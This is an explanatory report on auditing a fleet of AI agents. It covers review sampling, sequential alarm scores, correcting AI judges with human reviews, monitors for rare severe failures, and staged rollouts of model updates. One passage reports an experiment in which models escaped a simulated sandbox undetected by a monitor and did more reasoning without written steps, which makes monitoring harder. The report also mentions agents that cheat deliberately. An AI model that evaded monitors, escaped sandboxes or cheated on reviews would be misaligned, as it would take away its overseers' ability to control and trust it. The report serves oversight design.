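An overseer may also search for weak spots by repeatedly testing whichever type of task looks worst. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a statistical test for this kind of search. The auditor has a fixed budget for finding a failure, and if the budget runs out before one is found, the result can start to count in the system's favour. Without a limit, the auditor could always argue that the next test might find a failure.

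### Five reviews of every agent or 100 reviews of eight

The overseer could review 100 tasks by each of eight different low-risk agents every month, instead of five tasks by each of the 160. This would take the same 800 reviews a month and cover all 160 agents in 20 months. The comparison again assumes perfect reviewers. It also assumes that the overseer assigns agents to months at random.

| | Five reviews of all 160 | 100 reviews of eight |
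|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a fault by the 2% agent in one month | 10% | 4% |
| Within six months | 45% | 26% |
| Within 20 months | 87% | 87% |
| Chance of finding a fault by a 20% agent in one month | 67% | 5% |
| Highest failure rate consistent with a clean month (95% bound) | 45% | 3% |

Spreading the reviews gives earlier warning, especially of an agent that has gone badly wrong. But five reviews are too few to estimate an agent's failure rate with any precision, since one failure gives an estimate of 20% and no failures gives an estimate of zero. With a block of 100 reviews, the overseer can distinguish most agents that fail 5% of the time from those that fail 0.5%, and so can use the results to change a rating.

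The overseer can get most of both benefits by spreading the random reviews across the agents and concentrating the follow-ups on those whose work has shown a fault. An agent about to receive more authority should get a block of 100 reviews even if its record is clean, because the decision depends on how good the agent is, not only on whether something has gone wrong.

### Checking the results every day

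An overseer who checks the results every day and raises an alarm as soon as they seem bad will raise too many false alarms, because standard 95% confidence intervals are designed for one look at a fixed time. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated 200 streams of up to 3,000 tasks and recalculated the interval after each task. Standard intervals contained the true value after every task in only 53.5% of the streams. Intervals designed for continuous checking did so in 99.5%, but they were wider on average.

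A simple version of this idea keeps a running score for the low-risk agents as a group:

1. Start the score at 1.
2. Multiply it by 4 after each faulty task, because a fault is four times as likely at a failure rate of 2% as at 0.5%.
3. Multiply it by 0.985 after each clean task, which is 98% divided by 99.5%.
4. Raise an alarm if the score reaches 20.

At a failure rate of 0.5%, the average multiplier is 0.005 × 4 + 0.995 × 0.985, or about 1, so the score does not grow on average. Its chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most one in 20, however often the overseer checks it. If an update has raised the failure rate to 2%, the score takes about 280 reviews on average to reach 20, or eleven days at 800 reviews a month. For one agent with five reviews a month, 280 reviews would take almost five years, so the overseer also needs to follow up on individual failures that reviews find.

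A long good record pushes the score close to zero, which would delay an alarm about a later change. Restarting the group's score each month avoids this delay but allows, on average, at most one false alarm every 20 months. Bursts of related faults can also set off the alarm without any lasting decline. Ameur and colleagues' more general method allows inspection probabilities to differ between tasks, but its guarantee requires a known minimum probability and a stable failure rate. The guarantee no longer holds after an update, so the method must be restarted for each new version.

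AI judges can add information about tasks that nobody reviews, but their error rates may differ between agents. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three AI judges that graded agents' work on websites. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful attempts among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. An agent with long tasks could therefore look much worse than it is. In a simulation with four agents, correcting the judge's results with the same error rates for every agent never ranked them correctly in 250 runs.

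The overseer can use random human reviews to correct the judge. Suppose the judge marks 1,000 of the low-risk agents' 160,000 tasks as faulty. In the 800 random reviews, people find that the judge raised two false alarms and missed one fault. Each reviewed task represents 200 tasks, so the overseer subtracts 400 for the false alarms and adds 200 for the missed fault, which gives an estimate of 800 faults. This estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor, and it becomes more precise as the judge improves. In the simulation, a correction of this kind kept the bias below 0.3 percentage points.

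A company might also want to promise that few faults escape review. Gibbs and colleagues offer a guarantee on the share of faults that escape, but it is weak when the floor is as low as 0.5%. With 800 expected faults a month, the floor alone adds 25 percentage points to the margin after one month and about two after a year. They also offer a guarantee on escaped faults as a share of all tasks, for which the floor adds only about 0.13 points after one month. This second guarantee is less demanding, since a company could meet it for an agent that rarely fails without reviewing any of its work.

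### Failures too rare for random reviews

Suppose one task in 100,000 causes severe harm, such as deleting a customer's only copy of its data. The low-risk agents would do this about 1.6 times a month, but the 800 random reviews would have only a 0.8% chance each month of including a case. The overseer would take more than ten years on average to find the first case, and about 200 would happen in that time. Doubling the floor would still leave an average wait of over five years.

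For these failures, the overseer has to choose which tasks to review by the damage they could do, whatever the agent's rating. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that the potential harm grows with an agent's access and the stakes of its work. The company could require a person to approve every large payment, permanent deletion or change to security settings before it takes effect. If there are 300 such tasks a month, approving them takes 7.5% of the review budget. Reviewing them afterwards would help the overseer learn, but could be too late to prevent the harm.

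Some severe failures will occur in tasks that looked harmless, so the company also needs an automated monitor to screen everything the agents do. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically use one advanced AI system to monitor another by checking its actions and written reasoning. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of severe failures and 0.2% of harmless tasks. It will then flag about 400 tasks a month, including, on average, 1.8 of the two severe failures. The reviewers can check all 400, but only about one flag in 220 will be a severe failure, so they may grow careless.

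The monitor's own good rating can go out of date. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many properties that let monitors catch AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. In one AISI experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning.

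凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that in the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures do not show how often agents would escape in normal use, because AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. The monitor also caught almost all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

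Reading the agent's reasoning may help a monitor less than it used to, because an agent that can do more without written reasoning leaves less to read. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

If the company's monitor became half as good at catching severe failures, it would flag 0.9 a month instead of 1.8. The total number of flags would stay at about 400, so the overseer would probably not notice. Random reviews of unflagged tasks wouldn't reveal the decline either, because the missed failures are rare. The overseer has to use seeded tests, which plant simulated severe failures in the logs that the monitor reads. No person has to review these tests, so the overseer can run hundreds whenever the monitor or an agent's model changes.

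### The full procedure

The company can combine these checks as follows:

1. Log which model version, instructions and tools the agent used for each task, and group the agents that share them.
2. Give every task an inspection probability above zero, and record it before drawing the sample.
3. Draw the sample after the agents have finished the work, except for high-stakes actions that need approval first. Do not lower a task's probability because the agent reports no problems.
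4. Hide the agent's name and rating from the reviewers, and plant known faults to measure their detection rate.
5. Divide faults by inspections, correct for the detection rate, and weight each result by the inverse of its inspection probability. Leave follow-up reviews out of the group's estimate, because they cover only agents that have already shown a fault.
6. After a find, look for the cause in other agents that share the same model, instructions or tools, and review 50 more tasks by the agent that failed. If another fault turns up, move the agent to the high-risk group.
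7. Let ratings expire unless new reviews support them.
8. After an update, discard the old estimate and return to closer inspection.

Written conditions for moving agents between groups, like the factory switching rules, prevent an overseer under pressure from making exceptions. The overseer could also vary the floor as circumstances change, as some customs simulations did, but should never let it fall to zero.

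Inspection probabilities can also reflect how far an error would spread. *BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) schedules audits in teams of AI agents using a score that multiplies the time since an agent's last audit by the number of outputs its work could affect, including its own. With time measured in months, an output that ten others depend on scores 33 if its agent was last audited three months ago. A stand-alone output scores 12 if its agent was last audited a year ago.

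In a test with malicious agents, this method restored a team's performance to about its level without them. It used 17% and 28% less text processing than two more thorough methods, which performed slightly better. The method picks audits by a fixed calculation, but the overseer can make them unpredictable by using the score to set each task's chance of inspection and then drawing tasks at random.

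The faster agents drift, the sooner their ratings should expire. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) estimated that after about five weeks without an evaluation, one firm could no longer tell whether performance had changed by as much as it did in its largest update. The estimate was uncertain, with a 95% interval of one to 21 weeks, but a month is a reasonable starting point.

The company cannot renew each low-risk agent's rating separately every month, because 100 reviews for each of the 160 agents would take four times the budget. It can instead use the 800 random reviews to renew the rating of each group of agents that share a model and type of work. An agent keeps its low-risk rating if its group passes and its own reviews reveal no confirmed problem.

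Model updates need a faster response. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) recommends using a fixed model version where the provider offers one, and treating any notice that a model will be withdrawn or replaced as a reason for a new audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that a certificate list the model version it covers and the changes that would require another evaluation.

The company can limit the damage from a bad update by giving the new version to 20 of the 160 low-risk agents first. Those 20 agents do about 5,000 tasks a week. In a random sample of 400 of those tasks, the overseer would expect two faults if the failure rate is still 0.5%, and eight if the new version is bad and fails 2% of the time. If the company stops the rollout after finding five or more, it has a 90% chance of stopping the bad version and a 5% chance of stopping one that is no worse than the old version.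 The bad version would cause about 100 faults that week, compared with 800 if every low-risk agent had received it.

Resetting an agent's record can weaken its incentive to behave well. In Su's model, an agent has more reason to make an effort when its future resources depend on its past work, and a reset removes that link. The overseer can discard the outdated failure rate but keep any record of deliberate cheating and attach it to the supplier.

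In an ordinary month, the 4,000 reviews might be divided like this:

| Use | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Random floor for low-risk agents | 800 |
| High-stakes tasks | 300 |
| Tasks flagged by the monitor | 400 |
| Follow-ups after random finds | 200 |
| Planted faults | 100 |
| Targeted reviews of high-risk agents | 2,200 |

Each high-risk agent gets 55 reviews instead of the 100 it would get under Rule A, and together these reviews find about 110 faults a month. When a new version needs 400 extra reviews, the overseer can pause eight high-risk agents, which frees 440 reviews and prevents about 400 faults. Taking the reviews from the random floor instead would halve the chance of noticing a problem among the agents that do most of the company's work.
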